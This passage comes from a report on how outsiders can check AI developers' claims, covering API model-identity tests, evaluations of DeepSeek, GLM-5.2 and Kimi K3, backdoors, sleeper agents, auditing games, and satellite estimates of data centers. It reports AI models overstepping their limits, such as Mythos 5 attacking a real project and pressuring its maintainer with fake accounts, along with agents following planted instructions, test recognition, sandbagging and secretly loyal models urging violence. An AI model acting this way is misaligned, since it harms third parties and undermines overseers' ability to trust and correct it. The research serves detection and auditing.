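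The conclusion that Kimi K3 trails far behind the US models is less secure, because it depends on what the model failed to do. Its overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. Each network attempt stopped at 100 million tokens, which cuts off a wordy model sooner than a concise one. When testing other open models that summer, UK AISI had acknowledged that its setup probably underestimated them slightly because it had not tailored its elicitation to them. The finding that Kimi K3's safeguards let it attempt attacks is more secure, because more elicitation could not change the fact that it made those attempts.

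### Is the tested model the one people use?

An API customer cannot see which model produces a response. The developer may update the weights, compress them to save money, add a filter, or send some requests to a cheaper model, so a test result from July may not describe the service in August.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical check. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, many times each, and collects two piles of answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so the answers vary even if one model wrote both piles. The test looks at whether answers from different piles differ more than answers from the same pile:

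distance = similarity within pile A + similarity within pile B − 2 × similarity between the piles

The researchers measure similarity by counting the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose that two 50-token answers from the same pile match at 12 positions on average, and two from different piles match at 9. The distance between the piles is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If one model had written both piles, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles a thousand times. If less than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the API and the trusted copy are producing different answers.

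With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median 77% chance of catching changes such as compression or hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then used it to test companies renting out Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. For 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than if the company had substituted a different model. Each check cost less than a dollar. A mismatch does not prove bad faith, though, because a wrong setting can also cause one.

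For a closed model, outsiders have no trusted copy, so they compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. They can detect when the model changed, but not whether the earlier version was the one the developer described. Kimi K3 is unusual because its weights were published after the test. If the institutes kept enough of its answers, they could check whether the hosted model matched the published one.

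Monitoring a model for changes through its API has become very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning by requesting one token at a time and recording the probabilities the model assigned to it. Many APIs do not reveal these probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text. It uses prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so a tiny change in the weights can change which answer it gives. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and identified eight changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

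It is harder to notice when a company swaps the model for only some requests. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, and a test that allows for those differences can miss a substitution that affects few requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) adapted two earlier methods, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to allow for this variation, but neither could detect a substitute answering 10% of 200 requests. The paper's own method adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, then counts individual answers that are still very unlikely to have come from the claimed model. In 13 of 16 trials, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a 10% substitution, for less than 16 cents in API fees.

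In one of the other three trials, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The method never caught it at a 10% rate. An outsider might worry that a developer would make this swap to save money on its own service. *API-TAIL* also needs the weights of the claimed model, so it cannot check a closed model.

A dishonest company could also spot unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. It may need to alter very few answers to cheat. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers an audit of whether a model approves two groups of people at similar rates. If the audit splits 400 queries evenly between the groups and the model exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point,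 changing two answers is enough to pass. Testers can counter this by making their requests look normal and sending some from accounts that the company does not associate with them. Newer methods try to make natural-looking tests easier. For example, *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by which tools they choose for a task.

Testers who cannot get an official account may end up studying the wrong model if they use a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known closed models. Some of those it tested gave answers that matched a different model from the one advertised. *KBF* (2026) offers a way to check resellers against the official API, using questions at the limit of each model's knowledge. In trials across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms. This comparison cannot show whether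 the official API is itself misleading. Hardware-based proof of which model is running would address that problem more directly, but it needs the operator's cooperation.

### Accounts, terms of service and safe harbor

API customers test under the developer's terms, and the developer can close their accounts. Safety testers are especially likely to lose access because their work resembles misuse. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to send much the same requests as a criminal would. An automated filter may not be able to tell the evaluator from the criminal, and a developer that dislikes the evaluator's findings can cite the same terms to close the account. Researchers may therefore avoid the most revealing tests or not publish what they find.

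*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow rules on disclosing flaws responsibly, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect their accounts from suspension. The main difficulty is that attackers could call themselves researchers, so the paper also suggests independent vetting of researchers and review of suspensions.

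Voluntary commitments do little about a developer that refuses to cooperate, since it can refuse to make them. A law could impose the same obligations, but an American or British law would be hard to enforce against a company with all its staff and servers in Beijing. Even when a tester has a protected account, the developer still controls which model answers and can read every test.

### What published weights add

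Published weights let outsiders test a model even if the developer would rather keep them out. A tester who downloads the weights has a fixed copy of the model, and the developer cannot see the prompts, change the model during the test or end the test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists similar limits on the developer's control as dangers, because after release the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

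The legal position is often simpler too. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's licence lets anyone use and modify the model, and the extra conditions for large commercial services do not apply to private internal use. The main obstacle is the cost of the hardware, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).

With the weights, testers can also learn things they can't learn by asking the model questions. Suppose a developer says its model is safe because dangerous biology was left out of the training data. Customers can check that the model fails to answer biology questions, but only someone who can fine-tune it can find out how easily it learns the missing material. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this kind of filtering was effective in openly published protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Testers with the weights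 can also study the model's internal activity for signs of what it has learned or what its goals are.

Finally, other people can repeat the tests on the same model. CAISI and UK AISI each evaluated GLM-5.2, and both found its cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, although UK AISI found it slightly weaker in long simulated attacks. The two evaluators belong to allied governments, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation, but anyone who doubts the results can download the model and check them.

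However, the developer's own service may behave differently from the published weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own cloud servers instead of using the developers' APIs. It warns that those APIs might give different results, especially on safety, because a company can add filters around the model. Checking a claim about the service requires testing the service itself. An identity test like the one by Gao and colleagues can then show whether the service's answers match those of the published weights.

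### DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, with four American models for comparison. An attacker can try to hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, by planting instructions in what it reads. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. CAISI also sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of these requests, while the US models answered 8%. These results are ample evidence against any claim that R1-0528 reliably refuses harmful requests.

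With DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI checked a claim about capability. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded in May that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. Some of its scores show where the disagreement came from:

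| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
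| Rewriting programs (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on mathematics and was about level with it on science. It fell well behind on the hacking challenges and the two benchmarks that are not fully public. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so that score was accurate. A developer can publish true scores and still mislead by choosing which benchmarks to report, but outsiders can expose this by running other benchmarks.

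CAISI checked Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 in the same way in its July report. Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding. Z.ai also placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on the form of the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose. A claim that the model "refuses harmful cyber requests" would therefore hold in the first test but not in the second. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2, though it was less resistant than the US models to attacks that CAISI developed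 for each model. Z.ai had published no safety results for comparison. CAISI adds that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because someone with the weights can remove its refusals.

### How far to trust these comparisons

CAISI is better placed than most outsiders to test a model, but its headline numbers are less certain than they look. The eight-month gap it reported for DeepSeek V4 depends on its decision to give equal weight to five fields, including cyber and mathematics. More weight on mathematics would have shrunk the gap, and more on cyber would have widened it. UK AISI ran its own cyber tests and found that V4 matched a model released five months earlier on short tasks, but did worse than one released seven months earlier on a simulated company network.

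The scores also shift with the test setup. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 report but 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. The later assessment does not explain the difference. About three points would not change the ranking, but they are a large part of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

Token budgets are a more serious weakness. For V4 and GLM-5.2, CAISI allowed up to 1 million tokens on each hacking task, counting each input token as less than one. UK AISI's research suggests that recent models can do much more with larger budgets. The same limit also affects models differently. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a higher limit might have widened the US models' lead. It might also have helped a Chinese model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer. Results from a single budget can't show which effect would be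 larger.

For the safety comparisons in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested US models with the protective filters their developers add, and Chinese models without extra filters, as someone running them privately would. This is a fair comparison for a business choosing between the two, but a poor measure of how well each developer trained its model to refuse, because the filters may account for much of the difference.

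CAISI also has a political role. It belongs to the US Commerce Department and evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. When it released the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* cites CAISI's findings to argue for American action against Chinese developers. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found that V4 cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than other open models. Readers don't have to trust CAISI on the public benchmarks, because they can run those on the same weights. CAISI has a good reason to keep PortBench private, but this means nobody else can check the PortBench results, which are one of the strongest pieces of evidence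 against the developers' claims.

### What testing leaves out

Testing a model through an API or its published weights cannot reliably show how the developer made it. The Trump administration's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that the test results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers might do well on general tasks and badly on hacking, as Kimi K3 did. But the scores are weak evidence about Kimi K3's training, because it would show the same pattern if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking or if the tests had failed to bring out its full ability.

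A developer can also train many versions of a model and release the one that does best on the expected tests. Someone with only the finished model cannot tell whether it was chosen this way. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) argues that even auditors with the training data and code could miss it, because retraining the chosen model would reproduce it exactly. They would also need a plan, registered before training, for how the developer would choose which version to release.

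Tests of a public model also reveal little about the models a company keeps for itself. The institutes would have gotten the same results whether or not Moonshot had a stronger successor to Kimi K3 running on its own servers in July 2026. A developer may also internally use a version of its public model without the usual filters or refusal training. Customers can't test either kind of model, so evidence about them has to come from the buildings and chips that run them and the people who work on them.

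## Whether tests can show what a model is aiming at

The tests described so far show how a model responds to particular inputs, but a claim about a model's disposition also covers inputs nobody has tried. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". To meet that definition, a model must also act as intended in situations no tester thought of.

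### Two models with the same test results

Two models, A and B, could give identical answers on every test and still behave differently in use. Model A never puts a hidden flaw into the code it writes, but model B does whenever the code is for one particular company, which none of the tests mentioned. The claim "This model does not sabotage its users" is then true of A and false of B, even though both passed every test.

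Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Tests can verify that a model is like A only if no different model would produce the same results with the same probabilities. Here one does:

P(results if the model is A) = P(results if the model is B)

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so a tester who suspected B beforehand should suspect it just as much afterwards.

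Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built something close to model B. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to secretly serve one politician. The model acted as a normal assistant unless a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, in which case it encouraged the user to act, even violently. It gave this encouragement in about 70% of conversations with such users, and at most once in 40 conversations that only resembled them.

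Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five black-box methods, such as asking about it directly or writing the first words of the model's answer for it. They collected 30 answers per method from each model. Auditors who knew only that models can have secret loyalties found nothing, even when they were also told what triggered this one. Auditors who knew the politician's name did a little better, but no method worked more than 17% of the time. With only 30 answers, zero successes would be consistent with a detection rate of up to about 10% for any one method, which would still be poor for an audit.

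### Why answers alone cannot establish alignment

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts just 20 tokens long. Testers therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Testers could still draw general conclusions from a small sample, as every science does, if the untested inputs were like the tested ones.

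But a model may be able to recognise a test, and so behave differently on tested and untested inputs. Santos-Grueiro's proof requires only a signal that tends to accompany testing, such as an oddly tidy set of files, and a model flexible enough to act on it. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used an ordinary training method to fine-tune a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. The experiment does not show that commercial models do this.

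Different aims can also produce the same answers even if the model never notices that it is being tested. A model that aims to help its users and a model that aims for high marks from whoever grades it will both write good code as long as the grader can recognise good code. Their answers will differ only where a bad answer would earn a better mark, and a tester who can't tell that the answer is bad will miss the difference.

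So no number of good answers can establish that a model is aligned. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about black-box systems in general and also describe some practical problems. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A tester can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answer.

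### The case for testing behaviour anyway

A defender of black-box testing can accept all of this and reply that a model's aims matter only because they affect what it does. If model B never writes code for the company in question, it is as safe as model A. Testers then need to cover only situations like those in which the model will be used, and they can sample many of these. The results are useful whatever the model's aims are. For example, UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

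Testers can also make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from records of real use. Santos-Grueiro agrees that behavioural tests can find violations and set bounds on how often a model misbehaves in conditions like those tested.

This reply is convincing for harms that are common enough to sample and small enough to recover from. It is much weaker for a rare catastrophe, since by the rule of three, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million clean tests. Some dangerous situations, such as a model running most of a company's research with little supervision, can't be sampled from current use because they have not arisen yet. If someone built model B on purpose, they can create the triggering condition whenever they like, even if it is rare in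 ordinary use.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A dishonest developer could make model B's secret practically impossible to find by querying. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The bank can test the program as much as it likes and will find nothing wrong.

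The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The developer adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the input. If it finds one, the program gives the answer the developer wants. Otherwise, the program works normally. To set off the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, and online banking depends on that being too hard to do. If the signatures are secure, then provably no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored programs differ. The backdoor can also survive further training.

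That theorem covers testers who can only send queries. A second result covers testers who have the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of network. It assumes the developer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from one trained without tampering.

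These results assume a dishonest developer who sets out to hide something and holds a key to it, so they do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable aims. A bad aim that a model picks up by accident is not encrypted. The result about inspecting weights also does not extend to large language models.

Backdoors planted through poisoned training data are also easier to reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that if a developer teaches a model its trigger only through labelled examples, a defender can learn the trigger by running the same training on the same number of examples. This is little help to outsiders, who would first need to collect examples of the backdoor at work. The result also doesn't apply if the developer writes the backdoor directly into the weights. No amount of querying can therefore clear a developer suspected of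 deliberate deception. The theorems don't settle whether querying can rule out accidental misalignment, so evidence on that has to come from experiments.

### Planted aims and the teams that looked for them

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training the models on inputs designed to provoke it could hide it better. The models were much weaker than today's, and the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the paper showed only that safety training can fail to remove an existing hidden behaviour.

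Later work made such behaviour easier to detect and easier to plant. Lamerton and Roger report that MacDiarmid and colleagues caught these sleeper agents with simple linear probes. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers inside a running model to predict something, such as whether the model is about to misbehave. Nobody had settled whether probes would also catch models trained to evade them. Other researchers found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

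To measure how well auditors can detect a model's aim, researchers need to know the aim in advance, so one team trains it into the model and others look for it. In a well-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

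Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they attacked the model's behaviour, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. This supports Casper and colleagues, but one failed team is weak evidence. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the game can't show which mattered more.

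*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using an AI investigator instead of human teams. It covered 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests. The investigator made ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which another model writes many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

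This is weaker evidence against white-box access than it first appears, because the investigator often had useful evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A better investigator might gain more from the same tools. The best black-box tool also needs to send the model raw text outside the usual chat format, which people testing published weights can do freely but a commercial API may not allow. A paying customer may be limited to ordinary chat, where testing missed the behaviour in nearly two thirds of runs.

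False accusations are another problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team of auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting and probing, the auditors had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and accused all three honest ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly instead of one.

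Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This still helps with checking capability claims, because a tester with the weights can measure the restored ability without knowing whether the model was hiding it, but a tester checking a disposition claim needs to know whether it was.

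### Models that recognise tests

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. The model went outside the challenge and attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

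UK AISI then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders in the same way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
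|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same score, and neither ever tried to deliver an attack. But GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might well attack if the job were easier. A tester who saw only the two scores would have no reason to trust one model more than the other.

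The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on a real network.

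Good test results can be much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model recognises tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, that an aligned model never attacks, and that a misaligned one attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does. If a misaligned model never recognises tests, ten runs without an attack lower the chance of misalignment to about 0.001%. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it attacks in only 6% of test runs, and the same ten runs lower the chance only to about 6%.

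Asking a model questions cannot replace observing what it does. UK AISI replayed the July incident in simulation and changed the notes the model relied on to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. Even when the notes included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

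These results refute the claim that Mythos 5 reliably respects its limits, but they show less clearly why it doesn't. The model often wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated, which might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues think it wasn't, because the faulty arguments they identified always supported continuing the task. They suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training. UK AISI also had Anthropic's cooperation and access to the models' full reasoning, which customers of an uncooperative developer would not have.

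### What access to the weights adds, and why it is not proof

Testers who have the weights can look for signs that a model has recognised a test even if its answer doesn't mention it. Anthropic does this with its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The figure for three earlier Claude models was between 32% and 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for not saying whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anyone with the weights could investigate this by suppressing the internal activity linked to test awareness and running the tests again.

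Internal activity can also provide stronger evidence than answers can that a model doesn't behave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only check whether the answers differ, but a tester with the weights can also probe the model's internal activity for information about whether a user is liberal or conservative. If no probe can find this information, the model probably isn't using it. Testers can also disturb the internal activity, which may trigger a hidden behaviour without their having to guess the right input.

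But failing to find an aim inside a model does not prove that it isn't there. A probe tests for a pattern that researchers have already learned to recognise, and the model may represent the same thing in another way. Researchers have worked out in detail how some networks perform simple tasks, but they cannot yet do this for an entire large model. Probes also raise false alarms. In the sandbagging game, they flagged honest models because of those models' odd habits.

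Success in the auditing games may not carry over to real models either. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the hidden behaviours in their study came from narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and readable part of a model. An aim that develops gradually throughout training could be spread more widely and harder to find. No one can check the methods on such an aim without a confirmed example.

Training data can reveal problems that tests of the finished model miss. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of their training data for signs of trouble, and it picked out poisoned conversations even when these were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell. The black-box methods had found nothing in models trained on the same data unless the auditor knew the politician's name. Outsiders testing published weights can rarely make this check, because the developer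 usually keeps the training data private.

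## Satellite images and electricity use

A developer cannot easily hide the buildings where it trains its models. The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city and give nearly all of it off as heat. Anyone can buy satellite photographs of them without asking the developer or its government. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the price as roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Coarser images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are free.

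### What is visible from above

The chips are indoors, so analysts look for the equipment that powers and cools them. The table draws on the Federation of American Scientists and on Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, with a flat, often pale roof | Size and stage of construction |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few round fans, each several feet or more across | Heat the site can remove |
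| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | Heat the site can remove |
| Substation | A concrete yard with transformers and steel frames | Supply from the grid |
| Gas turbines | Units in a row with round exhaust stacks | Power made on site |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | Rough peak demand |

A warehouse can be as big as a data hall, but it has loading bays along its edges and no rows of fans. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. But Chinese substations are often indoors, and Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

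Satellite images are better for studying a known site than for finding an unknown one. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, the news, social media or other databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 79%. The database leaves out many smaller and older sites, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden.

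### From fans to megawatts to chips

Analysts estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI's method comes down to two formulas:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and network.

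At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. The specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large when it identified the equipment correctly. When it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW.

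Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates the uncertainty. Epoch AI calculated that its total power is roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, the share that goes to the computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The computers at Colossus would therefore get 154 to 385 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100s, or about 1.4 kW each. At that rate, Colossus could run between 110,000 and 275,000 chips.

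Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to use the site's entire capacity, said the site had more than 220,000 chips. That number is within the estimated range, but so are numbers a quarter higher or lower, so the estimate could not be used to detect a moderate exaggeration. An estimate based on the published 300 MW would have been only 165,000 chips. One likely reason for the low figure is that 300 MW was the supply xAI had requested from the local utility, and the site also had gas turbines.

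Analysts did better at Colossus 2, a larger site nearby. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers, estimated that they provided 200 MW of cooling, and concluded that this was enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that a later stock-market filing by SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, gave figures of about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW for the site's first cluster.

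Estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on the chip type. Epoch AI puts that first cluster at 278,000 H100-equivalents from 239 MW of IT power. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the building held H100s would have estimated about 170,000. A secretive company's chips could be harder to identify, and analysts would then have to infer the type from what the company is thought to own.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still support broad estimates of capacity. The Colossus 2 estimate supports this, but Heim and Pilz are right about chip types and actual use. Epoch AI says average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, and images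 of chillers don't show how heavily the chips are being used.

### Three claims checked from the air

In October 2024 the data center builder Khazna announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said it had broken ground. A satellite image from the day before the announcement supports this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and in August the steel appeared to be only nearing completion. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also originally promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for completing the first phase.

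Aerial photographs showed that xAI broke the rules at Colossus. It had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs, taken in spring 2025, showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. Photographs could settle whether xAI had complied because the permit set a number and the turbines stood outdoors, but few promises about AI safety are as easy to check this way.

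Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that a satellite image suggested only 350 MW of cooling. Even twice that much cooling would not have been enough for a gigawatt of computers. The site grew quickly, and Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW of IT power by the end of November.

Chips can't run for long without enough cooling, so a shortage of cooling equipment is evidence against a claim that a site is large. Ample cooling equipment is weaker evidence for such a claim, because a company can install it months before the chips arrive.

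### How small a data center can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks increasingly ordinary.

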